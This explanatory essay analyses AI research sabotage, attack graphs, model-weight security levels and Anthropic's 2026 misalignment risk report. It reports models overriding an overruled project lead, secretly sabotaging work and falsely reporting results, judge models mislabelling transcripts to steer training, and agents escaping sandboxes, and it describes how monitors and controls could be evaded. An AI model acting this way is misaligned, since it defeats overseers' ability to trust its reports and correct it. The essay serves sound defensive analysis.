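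This is convincing at the two extremes, but less so for a steady, moderate decline in quality. In February, Anthropic had admitted that it might not detect sabotage by looking for areas where a model did unusually badly, because research areas differ so much in difficulty. It also thought that selective poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. Anthropic meant this to be reassuring, but a safeguard that takes four times as long may not be ready in time for the model it was meant for.

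Targeted sabotage is harder to carry out. The model has to find an important opportunity where nobody is likely to catch it, then do as much damage as possible. Anthropic relies on code review, automated checks of agents' actions, and users noticing odd behaviour. It expects these to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. For example, a model can give a misleading interpretation of accurate data without altering any files that a reviewer could find.

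Tampering that affects later models gives defenders more time. Anthropic reviews security-related code more consistently than early research code, and its limits on network traffic provide a separate defence if a weakness gets past review. A model that poisons training data must add enough bad data to have an effect, but not so much that it prompts an investigation. Anthropic's automatic filters cover much but not all of its training data, and staff also make spot checks. The company rated data review a moderate mitigating factor in February, but in April it rated data review and monitoring together as weak.

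A poisoned successor would also have to pass future tests, which Anthropic expects to be better than today's. But if a model has sabotaged the research behind those tests, they may be worse than the company expects. Defenders therefore can't treat the four kinds of sabotage as entirely separate problems.

### Long campaigns and single acts

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered Claude Opus 4, distinguished harm that requires long, reliable execution from harm that a single action could cause. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

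In the full report, Anthropic (2025) claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on such tasks. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

The claims were based partly on tests of sabotage. When Opus 4 deliberately did machine-learning research badly, either the sabotage was generally obvious often enough for a monitor to catch it, or the work was still adequate. Anthropic warned that it wasn't highly confident these tests had brought out the model's full ability.

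All three claims are about what Opus 4 could do consistently, so they are good evidence against a plan with hundreds of careful steps, where the model would probably make a mistake that somebody noticed. They are weaker evidence against a single harmful act, which might need only one lapse in an unusual situation. Anthropic accepted that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

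The evidence against long campaigns can weaken quickly as models improve. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 95% chance of escaping notice each time it acts, independent of its other acts. It has only an 8% chance of getting away with 50 acts. If its chance per act improves to 99%, its chance of getting away with all 50 rises to about 60%.

By April 2026, Mythos Preview was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. The 2025 claim about tens of minutes no longer applied to Anthropic's best model.

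Anthropic rated targeted sabotage as needing only a few misaligned actions, but difficult ones, so a model's limited ability still offered some protection. The pathway Anthropic was least able to rule out in 2025 was a model leaking the company's confidential information to damage it, which required neither frequent misaligned actions nor skill. Anthropic also considered that pathway the furthest from direct catastrophe, and left it out of its 2026 lists of pathways.

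METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report and agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low. Its recommendations included tracking incidents, running more tests and filtering training data. In its review of a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed with the overall conclusion, but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would commit a single act of sabotage in an unusual situation inside the company.

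### What models did in simulated research

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found models sabotaging research in simulated workplaces. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested models from six companies. Another AI played the simulated coworkers and supplied their messages and files.

In one simulation, the model was the main research agent on a safety project at an AI company. The team wanted to remove part of another model's ability to represent its own internal states. The agent had objected that the other model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, but the project lead had overruled it. The agent could do the work, refuse or interfere.

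Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one run, and the other ten models hid nothing in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. In 88 of the 240 runs across all twelve models, the agent blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. This is less serious than hidden interference because a team that knows what an agent has done can usually put it right, but the agent has still overridden the people in charge.

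In the main case study and another version of it, the project lead discovered Gemini's false reports by checking the work rather than watching the agent. In the main version, Gemini reported a successful training run although the intended change had not taken place. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved material and whether the summary had left anything out. In the other version, Gemini also invented the results the team expected, and the project lead found out by comparing the model files.

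These figures don't show how often Gemini would sabotage real research. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they adjusted this simulation mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might behave worse in a simulation adjusted to them. The samples are also small, so a model that hid nothing in 20 runs could still hide something in up to about 16% of runs, at 95% confidence.

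In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Developers also use models to judge other models' behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues found that those judges could be dishonest too. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. Each judge gave 90 answers under each set of conditions.

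They then changed what they told the judge about how its answer would affect future models' training.

| What the researchers told or offered the judge | Wrong labels from Mythos Preview | Wrong labels from Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label would discourage refusals | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| The wrong label would discourage refusals | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| The correct label would discourage refusals, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
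| The correct label would discourage refusals, with an option to decline | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The transcripts were the same in the first two rows, so the large difference between them is good evidence that the judges were choosing labels for their effects. Some judges said so in their reasoning. Under the conditions in the first row, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave wrong labels 1.1% to 14.4% of the time. These rates don't show that they are more honest judges in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about and didn't search as hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

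The stricter definition and the option to decline both reduced the number of wrong labels but didn't always produce correct ones. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of its answers, mostly because it refused to choose. This is still an improvement for the developer, who can see that a label is missing but may have no reason to question a wrong one.

Lynch and colleagues warn that an agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and that a judge model might not report the sabotage because it shares the objection. They did not observe this common-cause failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid its interference but rarely mislabelled transcripts. The Claude models often mislabelled transcripts but never hid interference in the research simulation. A judge from another developer might therefore help, as long as it doesn't object to the same things as the agent.

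### Following the work instead of the attacker

A developer could follow the stages of the research instead of guessing the stages of an attack. Somebody sets a task, a model produces a result, somebody reviews it, and people then use it, perhaps to decide whether to release a new model. Sabotaged work has to go through the same process as honest work, so the developer can check it along the way.

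| Step | What might be wrong | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model has chosen a poor question or method | Have people or a different model propose alternatives |
| Result | The code, data or measurements are wrong | Keep the original data and have somebody else repeat the work |
| Review | The reviewer misses the fault or decides to ignore it | Use independent reviewers, and test them with work that contains known faults |
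| Use | People rely on the result too soon | Wait for independent confirmation before making a decision that is hard to reverse |

Anthropic already does some of this. In April, it said it did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research process without checks such as human review, validation of important results and code review. It also tries not to depend too heavily on any one experiment, and investigates findings further as it relies on them more. It rated its limited trust in Claude as a moderate safeguard against diffuse sabotage, but a weak one against targeted sabotage.

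Anthropic expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable, because staff will check them less. Checking less is sensible if the only concern is honest mistakes, but a model that makes fewer mistakes isn't necessarily less likely to commit sabotage. Developers should therefore decide how much to check based partly on how much damage a false result could do, not only on how often the model has been right.

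A check that finds a corrupted result is also useful whether or not the corruption was deliberate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He argues that incidental damage to a training process can have the same effects as deliberate sabotage of safety research, or worse ones.

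Science and software development already rely on checks like these, which work better against error than against fraud. Scientific reviewers usually assume the data are real. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel published invented data for years before junior colleagues exposed him in 2011. Repeating an experiment can reveal that a result is false, but many experiments are never repeated, and a failed replication doesn't show whether the original researcher was dishonest.

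Software reviewers have an advantage because they can inspect and run the code itself. Even so, in 2024 someone who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project put a backdoor into its widely used compression software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins were unusually slow. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new version, and the delay in adopting it prevented much of the harm even though the project's own review had failed.

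An AI developer can repeat experiments more cheaply than most scientists can, but if copies of one model do the repeating, they may share the same blind spots and the same reason to hide a false result. Using people and different models would be better but slower.

### Where stages help and where they mislead

The case for using stages is strongest for targeted sabotage. A false safety result can cause a dangerous release only if it passes review and influences the release decision, and the developer controls both steps. The model also has to target work that matters, so the developer can concentrate its checks on that work. If the developer repeated a random 10% of experiments, it would have only a 10% chance of repeating the one a model had falsified. If it instead repeated every experiment behind a release decision, it would repeat any falsified ones that the decision relied on.

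Anthropic hopes that detecting a few sabotage attempts would lead staff to the rest, but this depends on staff recognising those attempts as sabotage. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 essay, describes a hypothetical company that finds some of the bugs a model has planted and dismisses them as ordinary mistakes. Fixing those bugs would leave the others in place. Staff could instead look for a pattern, such as errors in safety tests that nearly always make a model appear safer than it is.

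Looking for the decisive stage can mislead defenders when sabotage is diffuse. Correcting one bad piece of work out of a thousand makes almost no difference, so the developer has to measure the overall quality of the work. Suppose a loyal model would get 10% of safety tasks wrong and a sabotaging model would get 15% wrong. A developer who carefully checked about 250 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

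That calculation assumes the developer knows a loyal model's error rate. If a new model has sabotaged its safety work from the beginning, the developer can't get that rate from the model's past safety work. Its error rate in other research may not help either, since safety tasks could be harder. The developer could give the same tasks to people and other models, but their abilities would differ from the new model's.

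A model may do poor work without any intent to sabotage that defenders could detect. Mowshowitz thinks a developer would probably catch deliberate underperformance over time, but is less confident that it would catch poor work caused by a lack of motivation. Training a model to do well on research tasks with checkable answers should help with both, and Anthropic expects some of the benefit to carry over to safety research. However, it rated this a weak safeguard and did not directly train its models to do well on safety tasks.

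Repeating an experiment can show that a model's answer was right, but not whether the model should have spent its time on a better question. To judge that, a developer needs people who still understand the research well enough to choose questions themselves.

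## Should defenders guard every stage or the steps an attacker cannot skip?

A developer with a limited security budget could put a modest control at every stage of an attack, or spend most of the money on the few steps that every route to the harm includes. Concentrating the money gives more protection, but only if the developer knows all the routes.

### Attack graphs and the smallest cut

An attack graph maps the known routes to an attacker's goal. In the version that *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes, each point is a state the system could be in during an attack, and each line is an attacker's action that moves the system from one state to another. A cut is a set of steps whose removal closes every route, and the minimum cut is the smallest such set.

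*Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021), an article about automated reasoning, gives the example of an intruder who wants full control of machine 2, a computer on a small network. The last step exploits a flaw on that machine and requires the intruder to already have an ordinary user's access. To stop the intruder, the administrator could close the network's file-transfer service (FTP), its remote-login service (SSH), or both.

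Suppose each service offers a separate way to get ordinary access, and no other way is known. To block both routes, the administrator would have to either close both services or repair the flaw on machine 2. The repair is the minimum cut because it takes one change instead of two.

However, the minimum cut may not be the cheapest. If closing the services would cost $1,000 and $5,000 in lost convenience, and repairing the flaw would mean replacing an old program for $20,000, the administrator should close the services. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes a method in which the administrator assigns a cost to each possible change and a program finds the cheapest combination that keeps the intruder from the goal.

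The program analyzes only the routes on the map. An unknown route's effect on each cut depends on where that route joins the known ones.

| Unknown route | If the administrator closed both services | If the administrator repaired the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A third way to get ordinary access | The intruder succeeds | The cut holds |
| A second flaw that gives ordinary users full control | The cut holds | The intruder succeeds |
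| A way to get full control without ordinary access | The intruder succeeds | The intruder succeeds |

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game between an attacker and a defender on an attack graph, and concludes that the defender should guard a minimum cut. If there is only one route, as in the original kill chain, every step on it is a cut, and the best one to guard is the step closest to the target. That advice suits defence against an attacker who starts partway along the route, as an AI agent inside its developer does, because a control is useless once the attacker is past it.

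### What a wrong map costs

Real controls rarely block a step completely, so *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) treats each control as reducing the probability that an attacker gets through. We can compare the two rules the same way, using invented numbers. Suppose a company has the budget for either five ordinary controls, each of which independently stops half of attempts, or one strong control that stops 99% of attempts at an unavoidable step.

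| Controls | Attacker's chance if the map is complete | Attacker's chance if there is a 10% risk of a missing route |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary controls at different stages | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| One strong control at the unavoidable step | 1% | 10.9% |
| The strong control and two ordinary ones | 0.25% | 2.7% |

The last column assumes that the attacker finds and uses the missing route if it exists. On that route, the attacker avoids the strong control and two of the five ordinary ones, but still faces both ordinary controls in the bottom row.

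With these numbers, the strong control alone beats the five ordinary ones only if the chance that defenders have missed a route around it is below about 2.4%. Few defenders could claim to know their systems that well. In July 2026, blocking direct internet access looked like a control on an unavoidable step, but OpenAI's agents got out through the package service.

The combination in the bottom row works best but requires more resources than either alternative. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), much of the research on attack graphs is about making such trade-offs on a limited budget, and some of it uses game theory to account for an attacker who adapts to the defences.

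### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, is the fullest public account of how a model's weights could be stolen. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, including exploiting out-of-date software, bribing employees and taking over the building by military force.

This list is a good argument for spreading controls. RAND notes that methods in different categories can be independent routes to the weights, so heavy spending against hackers doesn't make up for an unguarded building or a forgotten spare copy. RAND also assumes there are methods its experts don't know about. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A map based on published cases would therefore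 miss some of the most dangerous routes.

RAND proposes five security levels, each for a more capable attacker and each including all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | Suggested limit on outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No set number | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No set number | None |
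| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 | 1% of the weights' size a year, for researchers running their own code on the weights |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 4 | About 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | 50 GB a month from an isolated network, or special hardware that can't output the weights |

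RAND counts a layer as independent only if it can protect the weights even when all the others have failed completely. Testers must attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails its test, RAND counts the whole system as having failed. Meeting this standard is much harder than marking a control at every stage of a diagram.

RAND combines the two rules. It recommends defences against every category of attack and, from level 3 upwards, also a limit on one step, moving the weights out.

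### Why the exit is a good place for a limit

A model's weights are far larger than its normal output. RAND estimates that the largest models of 2024 already took up terabytes. One terabyte holds about 330 million 500-word answers. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer a terabyte in a little over two hours, but a connection limited to 1% of a terabyte per year would take a century.

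*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for RAND's highest security level from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists. It would keep copies of the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The main argument for enforcing this limit in hardware is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. It would work the same way whether the thief was a spy, an employee or the model itself.

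A limit at the exit is also easy to test. At level 4, RAND suggests placing software inside the protected system that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address. This closely resembles self-exfiltration, and a developer can repeat the test every night. There is no comparable test for whether a hundred controls would together stop an attack nobody has imagined.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the limit in May 2025, when it introduced a set of safeguards called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, covering attacks "from initial entry points through lateral movement to final extraction". The controls included preliminary limits on outbound data, under which the company's systems could block unusual traffic that might be a theft.

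Unlike RAND's limit, Anthropic's still depended on detection. Anthropic expected eventually to make its limits so low that even an attacker who had broken through much of its other security would find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed. Until then, the limit mainly gave the other controls more time to work.

Size does not protect the ideas behind a model in this way. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques that make AI systems better. The techniques are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some could leak in a brief conversation. Defenders therefore have to spread out their controls, much as they do against research sabotage, which has no boundary to guard.

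### What could weaken the limit

A thief may not need all the data, because models often work well with only four bits per weight. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a fraction of the weights might be dangerous on its own. The table below shows how long it would take to steal different versions of a one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 GB a year (1%) | Time at 50 GB a year (5%) |
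|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1,000 GB | 100 years | 20 years |
| A four-bit version | 250 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 62.5 GB | 6 years | 15 months |

For these reasons, RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size. It warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

The limit also has to cover everyone's transfers combined. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, or 1.2% of a one-terabyte model over a year. But it would allow about 50 such accounts, which together could take out 60% of the model's size in a year, far above RAND's own example of 1%. The combined total matters if copies of one model are working through many of those accounts.

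Legitimate output may grow too. A popular model that produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, would use up a 50 GB limit in three and a half hours. A cap on total data therefore can't protect a copy that serves the public, so the developer has to restrict what kind of data can leave, for example by allowing out only the text of the model's answers. A cap is more practical for copies that the developer uses only for research.

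Thiergart and colleagues assume the weights are much larger than the output the researchers need, and say that developers must find other controls if this stops being true. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

Finally, there are exits besides the network. Thiergart and colleagues would send large authorised transfers on encrypted drives, which need guarding too. An attacker could also train a new model to imitate the original's answers, without moving the weights.

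RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The arithmetic supports the first view for research copies of very large models and the second for copies that serve the public.

### What developers have promised

The standards are well ahead of the companies' commitments. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies.

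The draft lists models that sabotage research or steal their own weights as a threat but includes no measures specifically against them. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states would substantially overlap with those against misaligned AI, which seems right for weight theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry secure more capable models at roughly RAND's level 4, but doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously promised to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those promises make sense only if its competitors match them.

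An earlier change matters more for misaligned models. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A capable AI agent working inside the company is much like a sophisticated insider, so many of the controls might not help much against it, though the outbound limits would still apply.

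On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, neither company is clearly above level 3, the first level that RAND designed to stop insiders.

Pressure for government rules on AI security is growing. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should not leave the security of leading AI companies to private business decisions. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, and the companies that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

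### Can developers guard computing power in the same way?

A rogue internal deployment doesn't have to leave the developer's systems, so limiting outbound data doesn't stop it. But it needs chips to run on, so the developer could record what every chip does, compare the records with a list of approved jobs, and investigate any discrepancies.

These accounts wouldn't have to be instant. Anthropic calls a rogue deployment persistent once it has lasted a few days, and even a daily check could find one before then.

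A rogue deployment can be hard to detect because it can be tiny compared with the legitimate work around it, whereas stolen weights are large compared with ordinary outbound traffic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and a copy of its model needs 16. If the developer can't explain 1% of its chip use, 62 unapproved copies could be running. The developer would have to account for each job, not just check the total.

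Some rogue deployments might not add a job, because the agents could have special access to a copy of the model that is already running. Checking computing use against approved jobs would then miss the deployment, unless the records also showed whose instructions the copy was following and who had approved them. An attacker can't avoid using computing power, but using it doesn't look suspicious in the way that sending out a terabyte of data does.

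Some published measures would help with part of the problem by making it harder to start an unapproved copy. At level 3, RAND would keep the weights in a few central locations, let no more than 20 people make copies, and require several people to approve each copy, though its purpose was to prevent theft. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only approved, digitally signed code to run on the chips in a weight enclave.

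Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, notes that the monitoring still missed some employees and some work on sensitive groups of machines.

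In its July policy, Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect records of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Compute accounting would need records like these, but somebody would still have to match them to approved jobs. No leading developer appears to have published how it does this, or how much of its chip use it can't explain, so outsiders can't tell how well compute accounting works in practice.

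### What the controls cost researchers

*Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* counts both the money a control costs and the inconvenience it causes, such as downtime or systems that are harder to use. For AI developers, the inconvenience may matter more, because it could slow a company down, and a company that falls behind its competitors could lose far more than it spends on security.

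A control against theft could also slow down the research that might reveal whether a model is misaligned. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, often use software with full access to the weights, and RAND notes that popular tools of this kind don't meet its level 3 rules.

At level 4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours, so that several people could see them. The security team could also veto product decisions. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity or make it harder to work together. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or impractical.

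Level 5 might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility and have no network connection to another. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

Anthropic has already accepted some delay in training to build a new monitor. In August, it reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where unreleased models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Most of the training had since resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

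An outbound limit disrupts less work than a control on every task, because it mainly affects people who need to move a lot of data. But those people will ask for exceptions, and each exception is another route that the developer has to guard. Anthropic found that it had to work out how data was leaving its systems when it introduced its limits, and that this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

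## Do developers' risk reports show that their layers of defence are enough?

In August 2026, Anthropic published the fullest public assessment yet of whether a developer's defences are enough against its own models. The report makes a reasonable case that the risk from the company's models that summer was low. But most of the case assumes that those models were not good at hiding misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that the defences would be enough against a model that hides it well.

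The report describes the situation on 15 July. Its section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release Model 2.

### How Anthropic adds up the harm

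Anthropic starts with the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misalignment in these models, after its safeguards have prevented what they can. It splits the total into three parts:

expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other route + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two parts cover misalignment that arises by accident during training. The third covers misalignment that a person or another AI introduced on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data.

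Anthropic then divides the first part by the kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

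expected harm = probability that it exists × harm it would cause if it did × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it cause? | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Little | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
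| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with the harm | Low expected harm | Likely |

Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities because they are true by definition, whatever the risk is. They are still useful, because they let a reader see which claims matter most and disagree with one without rejecting the whole report. But they can't show that the ratings are right. They also need numbers, and Anthropic states its claims in words.

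Readers can attach different numbers to the same words without misusing them. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm. Multiplying that 1% by the 30% of harm left over gives 0.3%. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, gets 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

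### One chain for the model and one for the company

A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the pathways, and Anthropic doesn't think its current models are capable enough. This is the kill chain argument again, except that the model's own mistakes, rather than the controls, would stop the attempt.

The company also has to get several things right. For most harm that it could reverse, such as a falsified experiment, its argument has four links:

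1. A model that was trying to do serious harm would have to try repeatedly.
2. Some of its attempts would happen where monitoring exists.
3. Anthropic would detect at least one of those attempts.
4. Anthropic would respond in time to prevent the catastrophe.

A long chain is a disadvantage to whoever has to complete it. If each of Anthropic's four links had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have only a 66% chance. To raise that to 95%, each link would need a chance of nearly 99%. The company's real position is somewhat better, because a broken link doesn't always lead to disaster; for example, a model that tries only once might fail.

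The third link relies on repeated attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt has a 20% chance of detection. If the chances are independent, the company will detect at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. But suppose instead that the company always recognises one of five kinds of misbehaviour and never recognises the other four. The average chance is still 20%, but if a model makes the same kind of attempt ten times, the company will catch it only 20% of the time. An average detection rate therefore isn't enough to support the claim.

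The first link depends on how the model judges its chances of success. Mowshowitz expects that a model clever enough to understand the consequences of getting caught will hold back until it thinks it can succeed, so there may be few early failures to learn from. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its argument, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger.

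The fourth link requires people to understand what they have detected. Mowshowitz doubts that serious misalignment would look different enough from the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate. OpenAI's experience supports him, since its on-call staff investigated an alert in June and let the test continue. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents also show that detection can take months. Those incidents happened in tests, so they don't refute this argument about everyday internal use, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence about the speed of the response as well as the rate of detection.

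Anthropic gives other arguments for the cases that the four links don't cover.

| Source of harm | Anthropic's claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse research sabotage | Likely to be mitigated | It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and staff could catch it |
| Harm inside the company that can't be undone | Likely to be mitigated | It would probably involve self-exfiltration or a rogue internal deployment, which Anthropic expects to stop in time |
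| Use by outside customers | Less likely than harm from internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated | Outside use is a smaller and more cautious source of risk |

The second row matters most for an escape. Defenders can't rely on repetition there, because a single successful attempt may be enough. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future self-exfiltration, or that the damage would be limited if Model 2 got out. Outsiders can't easily settle this, but the company should bear the burden of proof, because this is the case in which a mistake is permanent.

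### The premise that most of the claims share

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of the skills this would require, such as reasoning without writing it down, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

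Several of the ratings depend on this claim, although none of the equations contains it. Anthropic often argues that it has looked for some kind of misalignment, hasn't found it, and can therefore treat it as unlikely. That reasoning is sound if the company would probably have found the misalignment if it existed, but not if the model could hide it.

Anthropic has four reasons for thinking that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

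- It has seen none in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misbehaviour was not subtle.
- It thinks the particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment.
- Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model's behaviour, found none.

The first, second and fourth reasons all assume that people would notice pervasive misalignment if it existed. A model that could conceal its aims would weaken all three at once, as in a common-cause failure, so the four reasons give less assurance than four independent ones would.

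The same failure would also affect more than one factor in the equation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the assessment there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned.

| | If the model is bad at hiding | If the model is good at hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assessment would reveal misalignment | 95% | 30% |
| Chance that the model is misaligned, after a clean assessment | 0.6% | 7.2% |
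| Share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent | 20% | 70% |
| The last two rows multiplied together | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The chance of misalignment is 13 times higher in the second column, and the share of harm that gets through is 3.5 times higher. The equation multiplies these two factors, so the expected harm is about 46 times higher. An analyst who varied one rating at a time would miss most of this increase.

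According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false, and that it may have underestimated its models' covert capabilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar premise, that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment, but listed it third. Putting the premise first makes it easier to see that other claims depend on it.

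Mowshowitz thinks the premise is probably true for now, but expects it to become less so. He also points out that it is hard to test, because a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them. AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for detecting misbehaviour. The premise is therefore reasonable for the models of July 2026, but a developer would need new evidence for each stronger model.

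Anthropic is less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, and supports it mostly with weaker versions of its arguments about pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz questions whether the distinction is useful, because the "context" might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave in almost all of its real work, and its misalignment would still count as context-dependent.

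### Are there only eight pathways?

Low risk ratings for all eight pathways are weak evidence that the total risk is low if the list is incomplete. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Its argument is essentially that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, came up with these eight pathways, and has a case for each that the harm is either unlikely to happen or likely to be stopped.

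This shows that the company made an effort, which has some value. But failing to think of a ninth pathway is weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that a fully green coverage matrix is weak evidence of security.

Mowshowitz's objection is a good one, because a developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each will look well prepared for those eight. Its record would be better evidence of how it would handle unexpected dangers if someone else had chosen the eight after the developer had finished building its defences. Machine-learning researchers test models on data they kept out of training for the same reason.

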